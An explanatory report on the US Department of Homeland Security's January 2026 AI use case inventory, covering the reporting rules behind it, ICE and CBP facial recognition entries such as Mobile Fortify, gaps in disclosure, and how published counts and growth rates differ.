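# The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory of January 2026 and ICE's facial recognition

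## What DHS published in January 2026

On 28 January 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a list of the purposes for which it develops, buys or uses artificial intelligence. Federal rules require most agencies to publish such a list, called an AI use case inventory, at least once a year. The DHS list for 2025 (hereafter the January inventory) has more than 200 entries, and published counts go as high as 238, depending on what is included. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that the list had grown by nearly 37% since the department's previous disclosure in July 2025. Much of the growth came from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which had added 25 entries.

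DHS is the cabinet department in charge of border security, immigration, airport screening and disaster response. It does most of this work through its own agencies, called components. ICE enforces immigration law inside the country. Its officers arrest, detain and deport people, and a separate investigative arm, Homeland Security Investigations, pursues smuggling, fraud and other crime. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the borders and inspects travelers at land crossings, seaports and airports. Together, ICE and CBP account for more than half of the January inventory. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 83 entries at CBP and 51 at ICE. ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year.

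The inventory's timing drew as much attention as its numbers. DHS was conducting a large immigration enforcement operation in Minneapolis, and federal agents had killed two people in Minnesota in the preceding weeks. In the sharply critical analysis *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, Hendrix (2026) discussed the new list alongside events in court. A federal judge in Minnesota had just listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases, and the American Civil Liberties Union had sued over stops and warrantless arrests in the state, including agents' use of facial recognition. MeriTalk reported that, the day after the release, Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine of Virginia asked the department's inspector general to investigate its technology purchases.

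The inventory also included Mobile Fortify, a phone app that agents in the field use to compare a person's face or fingerprints with government records. The news outlet 404 Media had already revealed the app, and Democrats in Congress had spent the autumn of 2025 asking ICE about it. DHS listed the app twice, once for CBP and once for ICE, and gave May 2025 as the start of its use. It also named the Japanese company NEC as the supplier of the face-matching technology. This was the first official confirmation of the supplier's identity, which Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* described as unresolved since the first reports. Palantir, a data-analysis company with a long history of work for the department, also appeared in a DHS inventory for the first time, as the vendor for three of ICE's new entries.

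### What one entry stands for

Each row of the list is an AI use case. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for agencies' use of AI. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, procures or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Because use cases are defined by purpose, one piece of software can appear in several rows, as Mobile Fortify does.

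One entry in the January inventory is a model that US Citizenship and Immigration Services, another DHS component, uses to check the ID photos people upload when they apply online for a work permit. The model checks whether the photo is good enough to print on the card. If it is not, the applicant gets an alert immediately and can upload a better one. Hysen, the department's Chief AI Officer at the time, wrote in *AI at DHS* (2024) that the check does not affect whether the agency grants the application.

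The other entry is Hurricane Score, which ICE had used since February 2019. ICE releases some noncitizens from detention on condition that they check in through monitoring technology. Hurricane Score rates the risk that such a person will stop complying on a scale of one to five, using factors that include past violations, time in the program and whether the person holds a travel document. Officers may consider the score, along with other information, when they decide how closely to monitor someone. Hysen stressed that the model does not make or suggest decisions on detention or deportation, but still classed it as affecting people's rights because it informs the officers who make those decisions.

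The contents of the new entries matter more than their number. The photo check and the risk score each count as one entry, so a 37% rise in entries is a poor guide to how much more AI affects people's lives.

### Where the duty to publish comes from

The inventories began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020, near the end of his first term (Federal Register, 2020). The order gave the council of federal chief information officers 60 days to set the criteria and format. Each agency then had 180 days to prepare an inventory of its current and planned uses of AI, excluding classified and sensitive ones, and had to repeat this every year. Agencies had to publish each inventory within 120 days of completing it. The inventories were also meant for internal review, since within the same 120 days each agency had to plan how to bring any AI that conflicted with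 the order's principles into compliance, or else retire it.

U.S. Congress' *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) wrote the inventory requirement into statute, making it more secure than under an executive order, which a later president can revoke. The act became law on 23 December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization. Section 7225 directs the head of OMB to require every agency to prepare and maintain an inventory, share it with other agencies and release it to the public, as far as law and policy allow. The act limits this to five years, so the statutory requirement will lapse by early 2028 unless Congress extends it. Another section gave DHS 180 days to issue its own policies on acquiring and using AI, with attention to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

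The order left it to the council to decide what an entry must contain, and the act left it to OMB, so the spreadsheet's columns have changed from one administration to the next. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' early inventories and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that DHS did not verify whether it had correctly characterized each entry as AI.

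The Biden administration tightened the process in March 2024 with an OMB memorandum, M-24-10, which for the first time required agencies to show their safeguards in the inventory. Agencies had to identify uses that affected people's rights or safety, apply minimum risk management practices to them by 1 December 2024, and stop any use that fell short unless OMB granted an extension. At DHS the number of data fields per entry rose from 17 to 54, Hysen wrote, and the list grew from 67 use cases in 2023 to 158 active ones in December 2024. Part of that growth came from a search for uses that earlier lists had missed. The department also merged near-duplicates and sorted out old entries for ideas that it had never put into practice or that were not AI.

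Trump's second administration ordered a rewrite of that memorandum within days of taking office. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025) traces the result, M-25-21 of 3 April 2025, to Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to align M-24-10 with a policy of American dominance in AI. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the new memorandum kept the expanded inventories and the Chief AI Officers, who oversee each agency's compliance. It merged the two Biden-era risk categories into one, "high-impact" AI, with its own definition. The January inventory is the first that DHS compiled under these rules. It is also part of the first round that agencies have completed under Trump, whose earlier order created the inventories.

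### Why the list came out in January

OMB had planned on an earlier date. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* describes internal guidance from June 2025 under which agencies were to send their inventories to OMB by 4 November and post them by 2 December. The first deadline fell during the federal shutdown of autumn 2025, which lasted 43 days. The administration gave the shutdown as its reason for postponing publication to 28 January 2026, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The final guidance moved the deadline for sending inventories to OMB to 22 December. Nextgov credits the January date to the memorandum of April 2025, which cannot be right because the June guidance still had agencies publishing in December.

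The deadline for agencies to put the required safeguards in place for high-impact AI remained 3 April 2026. OMB's final guidance still includes an instruction to update inventories "after December 2, 2025" to reflect agencies' progress, apparently a leftover from the old schedule. The postponement cut the time between the inventory's publication and the safeguards deadline from four months to about nine weeks.

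### Which version is which

DHS labels each inventory by its reporting year, and it has revised each of the last two after publishing it. Articles about "the 2024 inventory" or "the 2025 inventory" may therefore describe different versions of the same list.

| Version | Published | Reporting year | Risk labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 inventory | 16 December 2024 | 2024 | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting |
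| July revision | July 2025 | 2024 | Rights-impacting, safety-impacting |
| January inventory | 28 January 2026 | 2025 | High-impact; presumed high-impact but determined not; not high-impact |
| Revised inventory | June or July 2026 | 2025 | Same as January |

The stages changed along with the risk labels. DHS AI Explorer's *Glossary*, part of an online tool for searching the lists, shows five stages in the July revision, from "initiated" to "retired". The January inventory has four (pre-deployment, pilot, deployed and retired), so anyone comparing the two has to match up their stages first.

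Most claims of growth, including the 37% figure, use the July 2025 revision as their baseline. That revision did not list Mobile Fortify, although DHS says CBP and ICE were using it in May 2025. The omission did not necessarily break any rule, because the revision updated the list for 2024. However, a tool's first appearance in the inventory dates only its disclosure, so readers need to check the date field in its entry to find when use began.

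Sources give different dates for the latest version. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) refers to an update of 12 June 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported in mid-July that DHS had posted it that week. FedScoop is the stronger source because it compared the new entries with the old ones in detail. Both dates may be right. One entry, for a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration, has a start date of 11 June, so DHS may have finished the file on 12 June and posted it a month later. That is a guess, and there may instead have been two separate updates. Anyone citing the revised inventory should take the date from the DHS inventory page and keep a copy of the file. The revised inventory differs substantially from the January version.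 DHS reclassified some tools, deleted one entry outright and retired others, including Hurricane Score.

DHS's entries also appear in a government-wide file of about 3,600 use cases for 2025, which OMB publishes on the code-sharing site GitHub. That file came out in April 2026, before the department's mid-year changes.

### Four terms for reading the facial recognition entries

Facial recognition software turns a photo of a face into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face. It then compares templates and scores how similar they are. If the score passes a threshold the operator chose, the system reports a match. The meaning of a match depends on how many comparisons the system made.

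In one-to-one verification, a facial recognition system makes a single comparison to check whether someone is who they claim to be. Examples are a phone that unlocks when it recognizes its owner's face and an airport camera that checks a traveler's face against the photo in the passport they present.

One-to-many identification searches a face against a set of stored images to find out who the person may be, without starting from a claimed identity. Homeland Security Investigations' Video Analysis Tool finds and crops faces in video evidence so that investigators can run the images against federal databases.

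The gallery is the set of stored images. It can be as small as the photos of the passengers on one flight. The government databases behind Mobile Fortify hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). One person may appear in many of those images.

A false match links a face to the record of a different person. Hendrix cites a case that 404 Media documented, in which Mobile Fortify misidentified a woman twice during an immigration raid. Searching a larger gallery produces more false matches at the same threshold. If, hypothetically, photos of two different people passed the threshold once in every million comparisons, a phone with that error rate would almost never unlock for a stranger. A search through a gallery of ten million images would produce about ten false matches on average. The operator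 can set a stricter threshold to reduce false matches, but the system will then miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

An entry's title does not always show which kind of comparison it involves. Biometric Update points out that CBP's entries for traveler identity "verification" cover systems that do both one-to-one verification and one-to-many identification. The photo check for work permits examines the quality of a face picture without verifying or identifying the person.

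## What must be listed and what may be left out

How much the department discloses about its AI depends on seven pages of reporting instructions that OMB issued for 2025. They apply to every federal agency except the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. An agency must list a use of AI whether it built or bought the tool, and whether the AI is a separate product or a feature of a larger system. Officials who are unsure whether to list a use are supposed to include it.

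The rule on built-in AI is hard to follow because an agency can list only the AI it knows about. The FBI told the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General that suppliers may build AI into their products in ways a buyer cannot verify without technical details, which the bureau rarely gets. Some omissions will therefore be unintentional, while others are allowed by exceptions in OMB's instructions.

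### Uses that need no entry of their own

Agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system (roughly, a government computer system for intelligence work, military command or weapons) and any AI used within the intelligence community. The Department of Defense is also exempt, so OMB's instructions do not require it to publish any of its AI use cases. GAO reported in October 2026 that Defense officials had counted 378 of them as of February, well above the highest count for DHS.

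The wording of this exclusion matters because DHS could plausibly describe much of its border work as national security. The question came up in November 2023, when DHS belatedly added facial comparison tools to its inventory. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said then that OMB's coming rules should not broadly exempt such tools (EPIC, *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory*, 2023). The 2025 exclusion depends on the kind of system and who runs it, so a mission with some bearing on security is not enough. ICE's and CBP's facial recognition tools do appear in the January inventory.

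An agency may also leave out basic and applied research, unless the project is aimed at a particular application for the agency or there is an approved agreement to move the tool into operations. It must list any research AI that already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals. It must therefore list a face-matching tool if officers act on its results, even if it calls the tool an experiment.

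OMB names 20 common uses of commercial AI that an agency may report once for the whole organization, including transcribing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, generating code and planning travel routes. One of the 20 is unlocking a phone or other device with facial recognition, which is one-to-one verification of the owner. An agency that reports this way certifies the uses to OMB on a form and publishes the list along with its individual entries. Collective reporting is optional, which makes totals harder to compare. For example, the January inventory had a separate entry for a CBP source-code tool that seems to fit OMB's category for generating code.

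A high-impact use needs its own entry even if it resembles something on the list of 20. For example, summarizing long reports is on that list, but if an officer relied mainly on an AI summary to decide someone's immigration case, the agency would have to report that use individually.

Everything else needs an entry from the time the agency starts developing or buying the tool. When an agency drops a tool, it must mark the entry as retired in one more inventory and can then remove it. OMB defines a retired use as one that appeared in the previous year's inventory, so a tool that an agency adopts and abandons between two annual inventories fits none of the four stages and may never appear. ICE came close to this with an AI tool for screening job applicants' résumés, which it first deployed in January 2026 and had retired by July, according to FedScoop.

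Agencies may also delete an old entry that no longer meets the criteria, and OMB does not require them to explain why. In its mid-2026 revision, DHS deleted the entry for AskTSA, a tool in use since December 2024 that sorted customers' questions for human agents at the Transportation Security Administration and summarized their concerns. DHS may have decided that the tool was not AI, or that collective reporting covered it. If the agency had stopped using the tool, it should have labeled the entry "retired" instead of deleting it. FedScoop found no justification in the file, so readers cannot tell why DHS deleted the entry.

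### What an agency may withhold from the public

OMB receives a fuller list than the public does. Each agency tells OMB which use cases to withhold from the published version. An agency may withhold an entry if sharing it would conflict with the law or with governmentwide policy. OMB gives the example of the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. Those exemptions protect some law enforcement techniques, so ICE has more room to withhold than most agencies.

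If only some details need protection, the agency must publish the rest of the entry. It cannot withhold a tool merely because the public never deals with it directly. It also cannot withhold one to conceal inefficiency, violations of law or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. The agency therefore could not leave out a face-scanning app to avoid bad press, though it might be able to if listing the app created a real risk of exposing an investigative technique.

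People outside government can do little to check whether an agency applied these rules properly, because agencies do not have to publish how many entries they withheld. Waivers, which a Chief AI Officer grants to excuse a tool from one or more required safeguards, are a partial exception. An agency that has waived safeguards for a withheld tool must still publish the number of tools with waivers and the number of requirements it waived for each. Agencies may also leave the column of ID numbers out of the public file, which makes it difficult to follow an entry from one version to the next if its name changes.

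DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), a page on the department's website, describes the inventory as covering "unclassified and non-sensitive" uses. The term "non-sensitive" comes from the 2020 executive order and is vaguer than OMB's 2025 test, which lets an agency leave something out only if disclosure would conflict with a law or policy. The Justice Department attached a plainer warning to its own 2025 list, saying that it had withheld some information because of "recognized information sharing restrictions", according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The warning does not identify what was withheld.

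The same DHS page has a simplified inventory, which gives an overview of each use, and a full inventory in a spreadsheet. Anyone judging a tool needs the spreadsheet because it has the detailed answers.

### The fields of an entry

OMB's list for 2025 has 32 possible fields. DHS counted 54 per entry in its December 2024 inventory, so the form seems to have shrunk, although the two counts may treat follow-up questions differently.

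| Subject | Fields | What the agency reports | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 6 | ID, name, agency, component, contact email, whether to withhold the entry | Any entry |
| Status and type | 4 | Stage, whether high-impact, topic area, type of AI | Any entry |
| Purpose | 3 | Problem to solve, expected benefits, outputs | Any entry |
| Origin and software | 5 | Start date, vendor or in-house development, authorization to operate, custom code, link to any open-source code | Any entry |
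| Data | 5 | Training and evaluation data, link to any public dataset, personal information, link to privacy impact assessment, demographic variables | Any entry |
| Safeguards | 9 | Testing, AI impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safe, appeals, feedback from users and the public | Deployed high-impact uses only |

Some tools don't require all the items listed for "any entry," because the fields an agency must complete also depend on the tool's stage and risk. An authorization to operate is the formal security approval for running a government computer system. A privacy impact assessment analyzes how a system collects and handles personal information, and it is often more informative than the inventory entry that links to it.

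An agency must fill in the nine safeguard fields only for a tool that it has both fully deployed and judged to be high-impact. If either label changes, it no longer has to. In the revised inventory, CBP changed a tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity to not high-impact and erased the safeguard answers it had already given. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that once DHS lowers a tool's risk rating, "the file gets thinner". ICE moved its license plate reader, License Plate Capture and Analysis, from deployed back to pilot and removed its safeguard answers, all of which had been "in-progress".

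OMB's rules did not require CBP to erase anything, and the old answers would have helped readers judge the new label. The form has no field for explaining a risk rating. DHS did explain why it downgraded another tool, a search function for visa records, but not why it downgraded CBP's. A reader who finds empty safeguard fields can check the stage and risk columns first, then the previous version of the file.

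Even a completed set of safeguard fields contains little detail. Eight of the nine questions are multiple choice, and only the one about potential impacts takes an answer in the agency's own words. EconoTimes quotes the answer about monitoring in ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify: "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." OMB lists that question as multiple choice, so the sentence is presumably a preset option that an official selected and should be given about as much weight as a ticked box.

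### What agencies do not have to report

Agencies do not have to report how often a tool is wrong. They state whether they tested it before deployment and describe the data used to evaluate it, but they can leave out the results. A facial recognition entry can therefore be complete without a false match rate, the size of the gallery or the threshold for a match. The Cato Institute's Patrick Eddington made a similar complaint about the FBI's list, telling FedScoop (2026) that "we don't really have insight into the quality of AI that they're using".

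The form has no place for the number of times officers used a tool or the number of people it affected. Two face-matching tools could have identical entries even if officers ran one a dozen times a year and the other a thousand times a day. Agencies also don't have to give the cost, how many employees have access, or how many arrests or denials followed from a result. Some may volunteer such figures in the free-text fields, but they usually don't. Descriptions in federal inventories are typically a single sentence and rarely more than a paragraph, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026).

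Agencies state which demographic variables, such as age or sex, a model explicitly uses as inputs. A face-matching system works from the image and may have no separate input for race or sex, so an agency can truthfully answer "none" even if the system makes more errors for some groups than for others. Agencies do not report error rates by group, and EconoTimes notes that OMB's 2025 guidance omits an explicit 2024 requirement to assess such differences.

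The form also lets the agency describe the expected benefits of every tool, but the question about potential impacts applies only to deployed high-impact tools. The agency therefore doesn't have to mention what could go wrong with most of the tools it lists.

### How earlier DHS inventories failed

DHS has had trouble with its inventories since before the current rules. When GAO reviewed agencies' early lists in 2023, it found, among other problems, entries that omitted the tool's stage or whether the agency could release the information. It recommended that DHS add what was missing and follow the instructions. DHS agreed, and in March 2024 it gave GAO its 2023 inventory as evidence of progress, but GAO concluded that gaps remained.

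A separate GAO review, published in February 2024, examined the department's use of AI for cybersecurity. The inventory listed two such uses, and DHS officials told the auditors that one of them was not AI. Two entries are too few to estimate the error rate of the whole list. The cause of the error is more worrying, because DHS acknowledged that it did not check whether any of the entries were AI. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) reported this acknowledgment.

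The other tool was AI. It detects personal information so that DHS does not share it unnecessarily. But DHS had not documented where the data behind it came from or checked whether that data was reliable. Without that information, an agency cannot give a good answer to the inventory's question about data, even if it is willing to disclose. DHS had done both by January 2025.

DHS also changed how it compiles the list. Under guidance from October 2024, each component has an inventory manager who is responsible for accuracy and consults people who know each tool. A department-wide inventory lead then reviews the components' submissions. GAO accepted these changes and closed its recommendation.

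The DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, found in an audit released in February 2025 that DHS had left 66 AI use cases out of its public reporting. The department's entire public inventory for 2023 had 67 entries. Nextgov reported that ICE's facial recognition system was among the 66. According to EconoTimes, all 66 were on the department's internal inventory, and DHS had excluded them from the public one without a formal justification.

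Some of the 66 may have qualified for an exclusion, but without written reasons the auditors could not confirm that. The auditors said that DHS and its components had no "formalized process to identify, review, and validate data" for their AI reporting, as quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. The inspector general told the components to adopt the department's process for identifying, assessing and tracking AI. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that DHS agreed with all of the findings.

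The public list had already improved by the time the audit came out. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* called the December 2024 inventory a significant achievement and found that in many places it added to what DHS's privacy documents disclosed. Nextgov wrote that DHS "initially" omitted the 66, which suggests that at least some were published later.

Accuracy remained a problem in 2026. The January inventory listed ICE's Real-Time Language Translation Services, a high-impact tool for immigration interviews, as pre-deployment. The revised inventory lists it as deployed since June 2025. If that date is right, the tool had been running for about seven months when DHS told the public it was not yet in use. Listing it as pre-deployment also meant that DHS did not have to fill in the safeguard fields in January. Bowman praised the revised entry as a good disclosure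 but noted that it came a year late.

### How a complete inventory can fail to inform

According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information, but the article does not quote GAO's wording. The finding is probably a follow-up to GAO's 2023 recommendation that DHS fill the gaps in its inventory. Readers can check it against the status of recommendation 18 on GAO's page for the 2023 report, GAO-24-105980.

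Eight months later, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) were much harsher, arguing in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the inventory's entries are too thin for outsiders to assess how risky a tool is or how it affects people. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because GAO was checking whether DHS had supplied the information OMB requires, and OMB does not require the information needed for such an assessment. For example, ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify gives a start date, a risk rating and an answer about monitoring, all of which count toward completeness. According to the entry, CBP owns the matching models, and ICE does not train, test or evaluate them. The entry includes no performance rate or monitoring results.

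Levinson-Waldman and Stafford also made a stronger charge, that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. This is harder to reconcile with GAO's finding, but both could be right. GAO's finding dates from February, before the April safeguards deadline and before DHS deleted and downgraded entries in its revision. A field can also be filled in incorrectly, as the translation tool's stage apparently was. And the administration's standards go beyond the inventory's fields to include publishing summaries of waivers and using plain language.

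The argument about missing detail is easier to accept than the charge of noncompliance because anyone can confirm it by reading OMB's list of fields. It would hold even if DHS had filled in every field honestly and on time, whereas that charge depends on what DHS did with particular entries. GAO's finding is useful evidence that DHS filled in the form, but not that any of the tools work.

### The FBI's 139 approved uses

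An agency's public list can lag far behind its own records. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department and follows the same OMB instructions as DHS, listed 19 uses in 2024 and 50 in the inventory published in January 2026. Later that year its Chief AI Officer, Katie Noyes, told a conference that the bureau had 139 approved use cases and that some of them would count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026).

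The 89 additional FBI tools may be missing from the inventory for reasons other than concealment. The bureau may have approved many of them after January, and a spokesperson said that the additions would appear in the next annual inventory. Others may fall under the exclusion for national security systems, or be ordinary office uses that the bureau can report collectively. "Approved" may also not match what OMB's instructions mean by "use case." Noyes did not describe the new uses, so we can't tell how many of the 89 each explanation covers.

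Even if every omission is legitimate, an agency can use a new tool for many months before the public hears of it, because OMB encourages agencies to keep their public lists current but requires a full one only once a year. DHS revised its list in mid-2026, but the Justice Department had still not posted an update when FedScoop reported Noyes's figure.

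## Counting the use cases and measuring growth

Published counts of the use cases in the January inventory differ, although they all describe the same file. Nextgov and Hendrix counted 238, while MeriTalk reported 209 "active projects". FedScoop wrote only of "200-plus" uses, but its figures for active uses, broken down by risk label, add up to 205.

Most of the gap comes from retired tools, which agencies keep on the list for one more year. Hendrix broke down all 238 entries by risk label and FedScoop broke down only the active ones, so subtracting FedScoop's figures from Hendrix's shows what FedScoop left out.

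| Risk label | All entries | Active entries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 55 | 51 | 4 |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | 49 | 46 | 3 |
| Not high-impact | 134 | 108 | 26 |
| Total | 238 | 205 | 33 |

The 33 are very probably the retired entries. They would make up 14% of the DHS list, compared with the roughly 9% that FedScoop found across the government. The other possibility is that FedScoop also excluded tools still in development, but that would probably have removed far more than 33, because Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of federal uses with a known stage were pilots or not yet deployed. Filtering the stage column of the DHS spreadsheet for "retired" would settle the question, and should leave 33 rows.

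MeriTalk's total of 209 active uses is harder to explain. MeriTalk gave the same breakdown as FedScoop (51, 108 and 46), which adds up to 205. DHS retired four tools in its mid-2026 revision, but both outlets had published their numbers months earlier. Hendrix found a risk label for every entry in the file, so four unlabeled active entries don't seem to explain the gap either. The total may be an addition error, since all 55 high-impact entries, including retired ones, plus the 108 and 46 active entries in the other two groups make exactly 209. That could be a coincidence, and DHS may have corrected the file in the first days after posting it. In any case, 238 is the figure to use for the whole list and 205 for the active part.

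The 205 "active" tools include pilots and pre-deployment work, so not all of them are in use yet. Nextgov wrongly described all 238 as "being deployed", though the list includes retired tools and tools in development. Counting only the deployed tools would give a better idea of what DHS uses from day to day, but some of the stage labels are wrong. In January the Coast Guard listed FLIR 280 HD, a tool for spotting people in distress in the water, as a pilot. The revised inventory shows that it had been operational since September 2024, according to FedScoop.

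In the revision, DHS retired four tools, which reduced the number of active entries by four but didn't change the total, and deleted AskTSA, which reduced both numbers by one. Unless DHS added entries at the same time, the revised inventory has 237 entries, of which 200 are active.

### Three growth rates from one list

FedScoop's widely repeated figure of nearly 37% starts from about 150 active uses in July 2025 (205 divided by 1.37). A rise from 174 entries to 238 would also be nearly 37%, but FedScoop was writing about uses that DHS was "actively working on". Earlier starting points give lower rates.

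| Comparison | Earlier count | January inventory | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active uses since July 2025 | about 150 | 205 | 37% |
| Active uses since December 2024 | 158 | 205 | 30% |
| All entries, 2024 to 2025 | 198 | 238 | 20% |

The December 2024 count comes from FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it's using AI*, and the figure of 198 comes from New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025).

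The active list grew 37% in the six months or so since the public last saw a version of it. That figure is a poor measure of annual growth because it starts from a low point. If the July figure was about 150, the active list had shrunk by about eight since December 2024. The 30% is a better measure of growth between annual inventories because it compares active uses over a little more than 13 months. The 20% measures only how much longer the inventory became, counting inactive entries. It is lower because the 2024 list contained about 40 inactive entries and the January inventory only 33, so some of the new entries replaced old ones that DHS had removed.

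All three rates also depend on when DHS listed each tool. The July revision lacked Mobile Fortify's two entries, and adding them to the July count would cut the 37% rise to 35%. Other tools may also have been listed late.

### Did ICE double its use of AI?

FedScoop counted 25 additions at ICE since July 2025, and Hendrix counted 24. If ICE removed no entries in that time, its total rose from 26 or 27 to 51, an increase of 96% or 89%, which fits reports that the total nearly doubled. Any removals would mean that the earlier total was higher and the increase smaller.

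The two counts of additions may differ because it isn't always clear which uses are new. Without ID numbers, a renamed tool looks like an addition. Brookings had the same problem when it compared the 2024 and 2025 inventories across the government. It could match only a little over 1,000 uses by agency and name, about half of the 2024 list.

ICE's growth looks larger when measured from a lower starting point. After DHS updated its 2024 list on 30 April 2025, the American Immigration Council counted 23 active uses at ICE. A rise from 23 to 51 would be 122%, but the 51 may include retired entries, while the 23 does not. If all 25 additions are active, ICE accounts for a bit less than half of the department's net increase of about 55 active uses since July. That is more than an even split among the components would give it, though other parts of DHS were also adding tools.

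Some of the growth in ICE's public inventory probably came from adding tools the agency already used. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) draws on internal records that advocacy groups obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. It reports that ICE was running about 42 AI tools in May 2024 and that the public inventory listed 23 at the time. The American Immigration Council also counted 23 in the April 2025 list, so Mackler may have compared the internal records with a public list almost a year newer. Still, 42 is well above any count of ICE's public entries before 2026.

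Compared with those 42 tools, 51 entries would be a rise of only 21%. This isn't a proper growth rate either, because the internal records counted tools while the inventory counts uses, the 42 may have included tools ICE had stopped using, and ICE may now have others it hasn't listed. But the comparison shows that public entries can double without use doubling. ICE did add some new AI, such as the résumé screener it started using in January 2026, but the totals don't show how many of the other additions were equally recent.

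The gap between the public list and the internal records was smaller for CBP. The records showed about 75 CBP systems, 62 of them active, and Mackler noted that CBP's public page now lists roughly 60 active uses.

### Who has the entries and what they are for

CBP and ICE have 134 of the 238 entries, or 56%. They have 78 of the 86 entries that DHS categorized as law enforcement, or 91%.

| | CBP | ICE | Rest of DHS | Total |
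|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 83 | 51 | 104 | 238 |
| Law enforcement entries | 49 | 29 | 8 | 86 |
| Law enforcement share | 59% | 57% | 8% | 36% |

MeriTalk reported the same 86 out of a total of 209, which would make the share 41%. Brookings calculated 36%, which is the share of the full list. The count could be 86 in both totals only if DHS had retired none of its law enforcement tools.

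Officials choose the topic for each entry, so the 86 entries under law enforcement are not a firm count of the tools officers use. FedScoop found that agencies across the government had left the topic blank for a significant portion of uses. If DHS did the same, some law enforcement tools are missing from the 86. The categories also changed between years. Nextgov found 70 entries under "law and justice" in the 2024 list, seven of them retired, but that category may have covered different things, so the increase from 70 to 86 is a poor measure of growth.

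The law enforcement entries are more likely than the rest to be labeled high-impact. According to Nextgov, 35 of the 86 (41%) have that label, which leaves 20 of the other 152 (13%). MeriTalk's figures for active uses show a similar pattern, with CBP and ICE responsible for 32 of the 51 high-impact uses.

Counts by technology are less certain. MeriTalk found 38 biometric uses, those that use physical traits such as faces, fingerprints or voices. About two thirds were at CBP or ICE. MeriTalk classed 30 of the 38 as facial recognition, while Hendrix found "at least 23" uses of facial recognition, face matching or related identification. The two probably used different criteria. The inventory sorts AI into broad types such as generative AI, so anyone counting face tools has to judge many of them from their names and descriptions.

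MeriTalk's count of 30 includes software that only detects or analyzes faces, and Hendrix's count of 23 includes the photo check for work permits, so neither is a count of tools that identify strangers. The number of tools that search a person's face against a gallery must be below 30, and finding it requires reading the entries one by one. There is also no sound growth rate for facial recognition. The American Immigration Council counted 16 uses of facial recognition or face capture in April 2025, but only at the immigration agencies and DHS headquarters, so its partial count isn't comparable to MeriTalk's full one.

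### Why the entries don't weigh the same

Mobile Fortify's two entries are useful because CBP and ICE can have different rules and safeguards for the same app, but a count of products should include it only once.

Other face-matching entries also share systems, though the overlap is less obvious. Biometric Update pointed out that Mobile Fortify sends its images to biometric systems that CBP manages and also uses to check travelers. A fault in the shared matching software could therefore affect several entries at once. The thirty facial recognition entries represent fewer than thirty separate systems, and DHS has not published a diagram of how they connect.

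ICE's additions also include a Palantir assistant that helps programmers find errors in code and query databases. It counts as one use case in the total, as does ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify.

DHS reports many of its ordinary office tools in a second file, separate from the 238. Biometric Update found that this file discloses how many licenses DHS holds, so the public can look up the number for a piece of transcription software. However, the inventory does not disclose how many agents can use Mobile Fortify.

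The second file also makes the growth rates harder to interpret, because 2025 was the first round in which some agencies published a separate commercial list. If DHS moved office tools there that had their own entries in 2024, the main list grew by less than the department's use of AI did. The late listing of older tools has the opposite effect, and the totals alone don't show which effect was larger.

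### DHS and the government-wide total

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* called this a 105% increase, while FedScoop reported nearly 70% and Brookings 69%. The percentages differ because the three sources compare the same 2025 total with different earlier totals.

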